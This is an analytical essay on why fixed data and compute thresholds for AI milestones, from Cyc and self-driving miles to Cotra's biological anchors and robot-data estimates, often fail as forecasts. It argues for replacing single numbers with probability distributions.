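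The totals are more precise than the evidence warrants. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they extended the curve more than 100,000-fold to reach 2023 compute budgets, further than Moore extended his. They also didn't run experiments on training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains. Epoch AI thinks better data and growing compute savings both matter, but isn't sure that together they account for the measured progress. Better data could also help small runs more than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

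### Thinking before answering

Wei and colleagues' list also includes a method that lets an ability appear with less training. GPT-3 needed 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training to add four- and five-digit numbers when it had to answer immediately. Other researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps first, on a "scratchpad". This began to help with eight-digit sums in a model with 40 million parameters and 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, about 3,500 times less than GPT-3. The comparison favors the small model, because it had extra training for the task and its FLOP figure marks where the scratchpad starts to help, not where the sums become reliable. But the gap is so large that the method must matter a great deal.

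A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before it produces a token. Adding longer numbers takes more steps because digits may have to be carried across more columns. If the model writes down each column's result, it gets another pass through the network for every token it writes and can read its earlier results.

When researchers first prompted models to write out their steps on maths problems, without special training, this beat answering directly only in models trained with at least about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Wei's explanation is that smaller models got confused by the steps they wrote. Developers later used reinforcement learning to make such reasoning more reliable, and OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known model trained this way.

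Longer reasoning also gives a model the chance to catch its mistakes, which quickly improves its results under strict scoring. If a model gets 90% of steps right and then finds and fixes half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 95%. By the earlier formula, its success rate on ten-step problems goes from 35% to 60% without further pretraining.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the gain as being as big as the Transformer's on at least some benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because the company focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A forecaster who expected each new model to need a larger training run would have been wrong about GPT-5.

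Scores on reasoning benchmarks tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model writes, so each equal gain in score multiplies the computation needed per answer. A company might pay for that computation to get a proof or a difficult piece of code, but not to answer a billion routine questions a day. A forecast that a model will have some ability at 10²⁴ FLOP of training is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how much computation the model may use per answer.

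### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws also use training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators use this threshold to decide which models get extra scrutiny, not to predict when an ability will appear, so a harmless model above it doesn't prove it wrong. But the same drift affects it. As compute gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably do so within months. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. The threshold also counts only training compute, so it misses whatever a model gains by using more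 compute for each answer. The Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when progress in algorithms or hardware makes that necessary, but as of April the Commission had not committed to doing so. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

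## Why the numbers misfired: the cases compared

The nine thresholds below erred in both directions. Four turned out too high and five too low, at least as people commonly read them.

| Forecast | Origin of the number | Milestone | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, 1987: under a million frames | What a person or an encyclopedia knows | Learning mostly by reading | Cyc passed a million, and staff still checked facts by hand | Miss |
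| Speech, 2003: 600,000 to 10 million hours | A learning curve, extended | Near-zero errors, standing in for a human listener | A later method matched transcribers on one test with 2,000 hours | Bypass (Whisper's total is a coincidence) |
| Go, 2017: 29 million games | What AlphaGo Zero used | Superhuman play | KataGo needed at most 4.2 million | Bypass |
| Toyota, 2016: 8.8 billion miles | RAND's proof requirement | A fully autonomous car | Waymo opened a driverless service after about 20 million road miles | Bypass in a limited area, unless simulated miles count |
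| Musk, 2016: 6 billion miles | Not explained | Worldwide approval | Tesla passed the figure without approval | Miss |
| Musk, 2026: 10 billion miles | Not explained | Safe unsupervised driving | Tesla passed the figure, and owners still supervise | Miss, or a bypass if a small taxi zone counts |
| Language models, 2022: 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | What GPT-3 used | Beating chance on MMLU | A small model did it with under a tenth | Bypass |
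| Language models, 2022: 20 tokens per parameter | Fitted curves | Lowest loss for a fixed training budget | Llama 3 8B was still improving at 1,875 | Miss, if read as all the text a model can use |
| Language models, 2024: 300 trillion tokens | Estimated supply of public text | The end of progress, as others read it | Training sets may be that large, and loss is falling faster | Possible miss |

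### Better methods

The usual explanation for the failed forecasts is that the method changed. This fits speech recognition best, but Moore had limited his estimate to the techniques of 2003, so the mistake is to quote his figure without that condition.

However, a better method can't explain why a project would pass its data threshold without reaching the predicted milestone. Better methods reduce the data a system needs, so they should help a forecast that was too low come true. Tesla redesigned its software and the Cyc team replaced frames with a more expressive language, yet both projects passed their thresholds without reaching the milestone.

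Even among existing methods, the choice of method affects how much data is needed. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, applied four common methods to 16 large health datasets. They estimated the smallest number of patient records that brought each method within 0.02 of the score it reached on the full dataset. The median was 696 records for logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, and 12,298 for a neural network. The neural network's requirement ranged from 1,824 records on one dataset to 180,835 on another.

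Logistic regression levels off early partly because it can't learn complicated patterns, so leveling off early doesn't by itself make it the better choice. Its final scores were on average 0.028 below those of the strongest method. Half of the datasets were artificial enlargements of smaller real ones, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a hundredfold range for one method shows that a threshold depends on the dataset as well as the method.

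### Numbers borrowed from other questions

People asked how much data a system needs to reach the milestone, but in six of the nine rows (Cyc, Go, Toyota and the three for language models), the number refers to something else, such as how much a person knows or how much text exists.

The Go figure was too high even before anyone improved on AlphaGo Zero. The program needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. A forecaster who used that number, instead of the final total from AlphaGo Zero's longer run, would have had a figure about 12 times lower. KataGo used 4.2 million games, which is no fewer, so better methods explain little of the error in the number of games, though they greatly cut computing time.

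GPT-3's figure has a similar flaw, because the requirement could have been anywhere in the 13-fold gap between the largest version and the next smaller one. The small model that later beat chance was near the bottom of that gap, so the published threshold may have been about ten times too high from the start. Meta's LLaMA is better evidence of improved methods, since it outscored GPT-3 with less compute.

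Only Toyota clearly mistook the amount of data needed to prove a system works for the amount needed to train it, but the resulting error is among the largest in the table. Its target was about 440 times the road mileage Waymo had before opening its service. Musk's six billion miles was a more suitable kind of threshold because it was for regulatory approval, which requires proof. But miles driven with a driver watching are poor evidence of how safely a car drives alone.

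Borrowed numbers therefore account for more of the failed forecasts in the table than new methods do. These failures are also easier to avoid, because a forecaster can recognise a borrowed number without having to foresee a new method.

### Milestones that nobody had measured

The three clearest misses are Cyc's forecast and Musk's two. In each case, the forecaster published no measurements of how performance improved as the quantity of data grew, and the milestone was too loosely defined to make such measurements easy. For example, ten billion miles looks like more than a taxi confined to part of Austin needs, but it has so far not been enough for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

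A wrong number is hard to reject when the milestone it refers to is vague. Forecasters have long had this problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks what accuracy counts as reliable. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found another example in the same 1964 collection, a prediction that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had entered service in 1942, so Mullins's team suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

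A precisely defined milestone doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. The MMLU threshold failed even though its milestone, beating chance on a multiple-choice exam, was about as clear as one can be.

### Long extrapolations

Moore's threshold is the only one in the table that came from extending a learning curve to the milestone, so long extrapolation can't be the general cause of the failures. It still deserves attention, because a careful forecaster would normally extend a curve.

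Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) tested this with image recognition in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*. They trained a network on parts of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that it needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Using measurements up to 600,000 images, four formulas predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percentage points. But their predictions of the number of images needed were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000, because accuracy was rising so slowly by then that a small error in predicted accuracy led to a large error in the number of images.

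When the team had only about 125,000 images to start from, the formula that predicted accuracy best gave the least accurate estimate of how many images they needed. Following it would have led them to collect about 4.5 million images, five times as many as needed. A forecaster can therefore choose a curve that fits accuracy well and still get a very bad threshold.

Learning curves can also bend near the start. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) gave networks already trained on other pictures as few as one to five examples of each new category. The error fell slowly at first and only later settled into a power law. In one of their examples, a power law fitted to the slow early part overestimated the data requirement 12-fold. The curve for Lamel's transcribed speech bent the other way, falling most steeply in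 the first hour. Someone with only the early measurements may not know which way the curve will turn.

Small experiments can miss even the power laws for language-model loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are unusually sensitive to their settings, so the results of badly tuned runs partly reflect the tuning. They also warn that small errors accumulate when a forecaster extends even a sound curve.

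Distance alone doesn't ruin a forecast. OpenAI extended its curve for GPT-4's loss at least 10,000-fold in compute and landed almost exactly on target.

### Unequal units

Frames, games, miles and tokens all vary in value, so this problem affects nearly every row, but it rarely determines whether a forecast fails. Training compute is the clearest test because one arithmetic operation is much like another, yet the MMLU threshold was more than ten times too high. For text, Patel and Han's experiments suggest that a 2025 token was worth several 2019 tokens, but that difference is small compared with the errors in the speech and Toyota rows.

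Tesla is the main exception, because the amount of useful experience in ten billion miles depends so much on where and when its cars drove them. Better accounting of those miles would make the forecast easier to judge, but it wouldn't show how miles relate to safety.

### Who gained from the number

When Musk set the threshold at ten billion miles, Tesla's cars had driven about 7.3 billion with FSD. His threshold made the goal look close and Tesla's large fleet look like a decisive advantage. That is a reason to ask how he calculated it, but it doesn't show that the figure was wrong or that self-interest influenced it. The evidence against the figure is that Musk published no calculation and that Tesla passed ten billion miles while owners still had to supervise their cars. Both facts would count equally against a forecaster with no financial stake in a car company.

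People with little to gain from a number also got numbers wrong. Pascutto hoped someone would find that his estimate of 1,700 years was far too long. OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing able to predict its models, yet its forecast of GPT-4's loss was excellent. The company was about to measure that loss, so a careless prediction would soon have embarrassed it.

Whether anyone will check a forecast may matter more than who profits from it, because without a planned check, a forecaster has little reason to prefer a careful number to an impressive one. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range forecasting studies seem never to have been checked for accuracy by the people who made or funded them.

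### Is "keep failing" a fair verdict?

The nine rows can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people remember thresholds that failed badly or came from someone famous. Muehlhauser noticed the same selectiveness in arguments about long-range forecasting, where optimists list predictions that look prescient and sceptics list embarrassing ones. Nobody has a full list of data-volume forecasts. A hospital team that estimates it needs 500 labelled scans, collects them and gets the accuracy it expected has no reason to publicise its forecast.

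Some data estimates have worked. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 did, and RAND's totals for injuries held up well because people used them as intended, to judge proof.

Studies of other forecasts give a rough base rate. Mullins checked 435 predictions, each looking at least ten years ahead, from government, industry and research documents published between 1964 and 2000. A prediction succeeded if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the forecast period. For an event predicted ten years ahead, that meant up to three years early or late. The methods with more than 30 checked predictions scored as follows:

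| Basis of the forecast | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Overall, technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. The order of the methods makes sense, but the data can't separate the effect of a method from the effect of the documents that used it. Almost all the expert opinions came from a single 1964 report. Among the documents that used quantitative trends, forecasts in a NASA study of space succeeded 68% of the time and those in a United Nations study of agriculture 20%, a wider gap than the one between trends and expert opinions.

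*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more favorable result. Specialists scored 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and the average was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about technologies for handling information averaged 0.87, and those about technologies with mainly physical effects averaged 0.65.

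Most of the difference from Mullins's 37% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as correct if the technology existed by 2020, however early it had arrived, while Mullins required roughly the right date. Kott and Perconti also left out vague predictions and important technologies that nobody had predicted. A forecast that a machine would match human transcribers by 2030, because the data would take that long to collect, could count as correct under their rule and wrong under Mullins's.

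An earlier study by Mullins's group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), supports this reading. It found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, similar to the near-even split in the table of thresholds.

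None of these studies has a category for data-volume thresholds. For a threshold with a date attached, Mullins's rates suggest a starting estimate of between a one in six and a one in two chance of success, nearer one in six if the number is based only on opinion. This is only a loose guide, because Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, found its results hard to learn from. "Keep failing" fairly describes numbers that people borrow or leave unexplained, but not data estimates in general.

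### When a fixed quantity works

A stated amount of data should be a good forecast under four conditions:

- The method stays the same.
- The new data come from the same source as the old.
- The milestone lies inside the range already measured, or close to it.
- Performance changes smoothly as data grows.

None of the table's thresholds that people used to predict an ability meets all four conditions. Moore's comes closest, since he fixed the method, the type of speech and a fairly smooth measure, but his target was thousands of times the amount of data he had.

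Language models show why smoothness and a constant source matter. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, wandered or got worse. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, although both teams trained models on the same collection of web text. Their set-ups differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

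Staying close to the measured range helps because a team can correct its estimate as it goes. In simulations that started with a tenth of ImageNet, Lucas and colleagues found that a single estimate from a power law could lead a team to collect as little as 43% of the images it needed. When the team collected in up to five rounds and refit the curve after each, the worst case rose to 85%.

Medical researchers often work under these conditions, because labelling records takes expert time and they need to know when to stop. Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, used sentences from hospital discharge summaries that people had labelled with the patient's smoking status. One task was to separate smokers from non-smokers, and another to separate past smokers from current ones. A third dataset contained waveforms. The researchers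 trained a standard classifier on 16 examples, then 32, then 48 and so on, and fitted the curve

accuracy = 1 − a − b × N^c

where N is the number of labelled examples, a is the error that no amount of data removes, b sets the size of the remaining error, and c is a negative number that sets how fast it shrinks. They gave the later points more weight, since performance on a larger sample is a better guide to what comes next. Across 568 fits, they needed between 80 and 560 labelled examples, depending on the dataset and how they chose the examples, to predict later accuracy with an average error below one percentage point.

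This is a good result, but a real project would find it harder to achieve. Figueroa and colleagues averaged each curve over 100 repetitions, while a hospital usually has one set of labels and a bumpier curve. A one-point error in predicted accuracy can also greatly change the estimate of how many examples a team needs. Suppose the error that more data can remove is 5 points at 500 examples and falls with the square root of the sample size. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,400 examples, but if the curve is off by one point in either direction, the estimate could be about 800 or about 3,100.

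Other medical teams use the same approach. *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of Hematologic Diseases in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* fits a curve to results from spine scans and estimates that 85% accuracy would require more than 553 training samples. *External validation of machine learning models* proposes that researchers stop collecting training data when the curve predicts that more would bring too little improvement to be worthwhile, so they don't have to set a total in advance.

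## Replacing the single number with a range

A forecaster who is unsure how much data an ability takes can give a probability distribution instead of one number. Take Musk's ten billion miles. Suppose that the miles Tesla needs have a median of 10 billion and a standard deviation of one factor of ten, which puts about a 68% chance on a requirement between 1 billion and 100 billion. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The chance that N miles are enough is then

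chance = Φ(log₁₀(N / 10 billion))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

| Miles driven | Chance of success by then | Chance if 10 billion has passed without success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 50% | |
| 20 billion | 62% | 24% |
| 50 billion | 76% | 52% |
| 100 billion | 84% | 68% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Passing 10 billion miles without success rules out the lower half of the distribution. About 12 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 24%, lie between 10 and 20 billion, and the median of what remains is about 47 billion. A forecaster who published this distribution would therefore have a rule, set in advance, for moving from 10 billion to 47 billion after a failure, while one who published only "10 billion" would not.

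Tesla's fleet was driving 29 million miles a day in spring 2026. At that rate, it would take about a year to go from 10 billion to 20 billion miles, and eight and a half years to go from 10 billion to 100 billion. By early December the fleet had driven about 16 billion miles. This distribution gives only a 16% chance of success between 10 and 16 billion, so the lack of success so far is only weak evidence against it.

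The spread matters as much as the median. If the standard deviation is a factor of two instead of ten, the chance of success between 10 and 20 billion miles, given failure at 10 billion, rises from 24% to 68%. Failure at 20 billion would then count much more heavily against the forecast. A forecast with a wide spread is less likely to be proved wrong, but it takes far longer to test.

A distribution can also include the possibility that no amount of data is enough with the current method. If the probability of that is 20% at the start, it rises to 33% after 10 billion miles without success, and the chance of success by 20 billion falls to 16%.

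### Six estimates from biology

The most developed forecast of this kind is about training compute. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report from the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra weighted six comparisons from biology, called anchors.

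| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size that learns from half-minute stretches of experience | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with nine-hour stretches | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
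| Long horizon | The brain-sized network, with year-long stretches | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

The medians are 13 factors of ten apart, and Cotra also spread each anchor over several factors of ten. For the three horizon anchors, the calculation was

training compute = F × H × n

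F is the computation for one second of experience at human speed, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. That feedback is immediate when a model learns to predict the next word, but it might take months when a model masters a new profession. The number of data points, n, grows with the size of the network. For the medium horizon of about 32,000 seconds, the median requirement implies an n of around 10¹⁴. Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty.

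The lifetime anchor resembles the reasoning behind Cyc's million frames. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft. Cotra distrusted that figure because babies start with abilities from evolution, and because GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading. Cotra therefore set the anchor's median 1,000 times higher and gave the anchor a small weight.

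Cotra then reduced the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because if that much were enough, someone would probably have built transformative AI already. This is the same step as ruling out the first 10 billion miles in the Tesla example. Cotra's adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10²¹ such creatures, each performing 10⁴ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, would perform 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Cotra used this very uncertain estimate to mark the high end of the range, and gave a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough.

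### From compute to dates

Cotra used three projected trends to convert the requirement into dates, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, up to a limit. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result was an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

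Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 2% and 45% respectively, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Her best guess was 18%. Two people could therefore accept the whole method and still disagree widely about how likely transformative AI was by then.

By 2022, Cotra's own median forecast had moved earlier, to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, according to Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts. One reason was that Cotra had lowered the bar and now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because that would speed up everything else. Another was that the 2020 report had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought by a factor of almost ten. In a later exchange, Cotra gave a 25% chance by 2028 and an even chance by 2031 or 2032, while the original model had about 5% and 10% for the same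 dates. But these later odds were for a weaker milestone than transformative AI, so part of the change came from the milestone rather than the evidence.

In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research at the leading company by the end of the year. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the software engineering predictions from the same day already felt "much too conservative".

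### The trend that Cotra left as a single number

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report and expected it to affect millions of dollars in funding. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he asked why its dates had come to look about twenty years too late. He concluded that the anchors contributed little to the error, which came mainly from underestimating the growth of effective compute (available compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Cotra had assumed it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but Epoch AI's data showed a factor of 10.7. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year rather than the assumed 1.3-fold.

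Cotra had taken the algorithmic trend mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. Researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test like that one, so Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment made the estimate worse, because even the unadjusted trend of about 1.7-fold a year was too slow. Cotra had warned readers, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

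A rough calculation shows why this number mattered so much. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the median for the medium horizon is 11 orders of magnitude higher.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow by 11 factors of ten | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Cotra's trends for after 2025) | 28 years | 2048 |
| 3.6 times | 20 years | 2040 |
| 10.7 times | 11 years | 2031 |

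At the fastest of these rates, making the requirement 1,000 times larger adds only about three years, while choosing the wrong growth rate can add 17 years. This is why, as Alexander notes, removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the forecast.

Cotra gave the requirement an enormous range but used single values for the trends that determined the dates, and a range for one input does not make a forecast calibrated if the other inputs are fixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the single values in 2022 and concluded that the forecast was overconfident. The blogger nostalgebraist had also singled out the algorithmic estimate as weak. By Alexander's estimate, the 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

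The corrected date of 2030 also calls for caution. It comes from a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's rates into a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Alexander likes this result because it matches what people in the field now expect, but that agreement doesn't show the date is right. An economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had not happened by December 2026. The forecast depends on growth of 10.7 times a year continuing, which requires further gains in algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending on compute.

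### Moravec's 2010 and Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary conversations that begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs roughly ten trillion operations a second, extended the trend in computer speed to that figure, and projected that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

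Yudkowsky thought Moravec had made a more basic mistake than misjudging the brain's speed. In his view, the computation an ability takes depends on what the builders know, and a count of the brain's operations is a poor guide to what a machine that works differently will need. Builders who know too little will waste computation, and finding a better method will greatly reduce how much they need. He thought people could predict that AI would arrive *eventually*, much as they had predicted aircraft and nuclear weapons, but that almost nobody gets the timing right until about two years beforehand. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

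In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for limiting the range of possible dates. If developers could get transformative AI by training a huge network with 2020 methods, a better idea would only bring the date forward. The year they could afford that training is therefore a soft latest date.

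This is a good defence of the anchors because it doesn't assume that a computer works like a brain, but it does assume that the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky points out that developers who don't understand intelligence might need more computation than biology used, in which case the estimate is not an upper bound. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" covers that possibility, though nobody knows whether 10% is enough.

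The defence also fits Karnofsky's use of the report better than Cotra's. Cotra said in 2022 that the model's results had been close to an overall best guess at the time, and a date can be too late as a best guess even if it is correct as an upper bound.

Events since then have partly supported each side. Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make the compute calculation irrelevant, and in Alexander's judgment that hasn't happened. Progress has come largely from more compute and measurable gains in efficiency. Yet Yudkowsky's view that the dates were too late now looks right. He had argued that either existing methods would succeed before 2050 or someone would find new ones, and existing methods seem to be succeeding. Moravec's failure also looks less damaging to Cotra than it did in 2021. He gave a single figure for the hardware and left out the compute needed for training, while Cotra estimated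 that compute and allowed for an error of many orders of magnitude.

### An upper bound from scaling laws

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" uses the learning curves of language models instead of biology. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts with a model that writes scientific papers. If an expert judge cannot tell these papers from those by human scientists, however carefully the judge reads, the model could do the scientists' written work. The compute needed to reach that level is therefore at least enough to automate the work.

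The loss shows how close a model is. Its gap above the lowest possible loss is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge that the writer is a machine. This evidence adds up, so a model that must pass as human for k tokens needs

gap ≤ T / k

where T is the total evidence the judge requires. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* calls success at this "k-performance".

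The compute needed to fool the judge rises steeply with the length of the passage. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks as compute to the power −0.15, given the best split of compute between model size and training text. Fooling the judge for ten times as long requires a gap one-tenth the size, which takes about three million times as much compute.

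| Length of text | Largest allowed gap, if the judge wants odds of ten to one | Compute by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.023 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.0023 | about 8 × 10³⁶ |

These figures are for a perfect judge. If a human expert needs ten times as much text to notice the same differences, the requirement for 1,000 tokens falls to the figure given for 100 tokens. A guess about how observant people are can therefore change the answer as much as switching between any two of Cotra's neighbouring anchors.

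The extrapolation is also extremely long, because the second row assumes more than ten trillion times Chinchilla's training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues give the lowest possible loss as 1.69, and the rounding error in that figure alone could exceed the 0.0023 the calculation depends on. A small bend in the curve could make the real requirement much higher, in which case the calculated figure would not be an upper bound.

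If the curve does hold, the bound is probably loose, because a model can be better than people at a job and still be easy to recognise as a machine. AlphaGo, for example, did not have to play like Lee Sedol to beat him. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, loosen the bound further. Barnett's personal estimate for transformative AI was about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

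Epoch AI turned the method into an interactive forecast of dates, and warned that its outputs show what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not the authors' "all-things-considered views". Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, noted that the default forecast differs less from Cotra's than it first appears to. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because both methods use trends in prices, spending and algorithms to convert compute into dates.

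### 100,000 years of robot data

A current claim about robotics would also benefit from a range. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that robots lack the data that made language models work. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs video combined with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest dataset of that kind reported by August 2025 held about one year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

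The conversion is easy to check for text. Cotra counted GPT-3's 300 billion tokens as about 100 billion seconds of reading, or three tokens a second. At that speed, reading the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would take about 160,000 years.

However, the figure is another borrowed number when used as a requirement for robots, because it measures how much data developers used to train one type of model. A robot can also start from a network that has already learned what a towel is from text and images, though it still has to learn how towels move. A second of reading may be worth much more or much less as training data than a second of folding.

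The date also assumes that people keep collecting one year of data per year. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* puts humanoid robot production at about 10,000 a year. If 10,000 robots each recorded eight hours a day, they would produce 100,000 years of data in 30 years. Goldberg did not mean the date literally. He expects robots to collect data and improve while doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is much faster than one year of data per year, but all of the data comes from sorting packages.

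Researchers are also looking for substitutes. Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, but badly for handling objects, because friction and tiny deformations are hard to model and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but software cannot yet recover their finger movements precisely enough. Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, such as programs that plan an arm's path from geometry, so that robots become useful sooner.

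According to The Robot Report, others, including Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect data to be enough within a few years. Both sell products that would benefit, while Goldberg's company sells the combined approach. Roboticists without an obvious stake disagree too. Some also doubt the hardware, since a hand with clumsy thumbs and little sense of touch may fail however much data its network is trained on. Goldberg kept to his position in Goldberg and Euchner's January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

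"General-purpose robot" is too vague to settle the argument. A version that someone could check might read as follows:

- **Method:** a developer takes a network pretrained on text, images and video, and trains it by 2025 methods on recordings of real robots handling objects. Simulated practice does not count towards the total and makes up less than a tenth of the robot training.
- **Data:** years of recorded movement, across at least 1,000 different tasks and 1,000 different places.
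- **Milestone:** one robot attempts 20 household tasks, such as folding laundry and loading a dishwasher, in each of 50 homes it has never entered. Independent judges choose the tasks and homes after the developer has frozen the software. The robot completes at least 90% of the 1,000 attempts without human help or damage.

For the requirement, suppose a median of 1,000 years and a standard deviation of one and a half factors of ten, with a 10% chance that no amount of data is enough for this method. The median is a judgment. It lies between the one year that had produced promising but limited robots and the 100,000 years that Goldberg borrowed from language models, somewhat nearer the top on a scale of factors of ten. Ruling out success at one year gives:

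| Varied robot data | Chance that it is enough | Time for 1,000 robots recording eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% | 11 days |
| 100 years | 21% | about 4 months |
| 1,000 years | 44% | 3 years |
| 10,000 years | 67% | 30 years |
| 100,000 years | 81% | 300 years |

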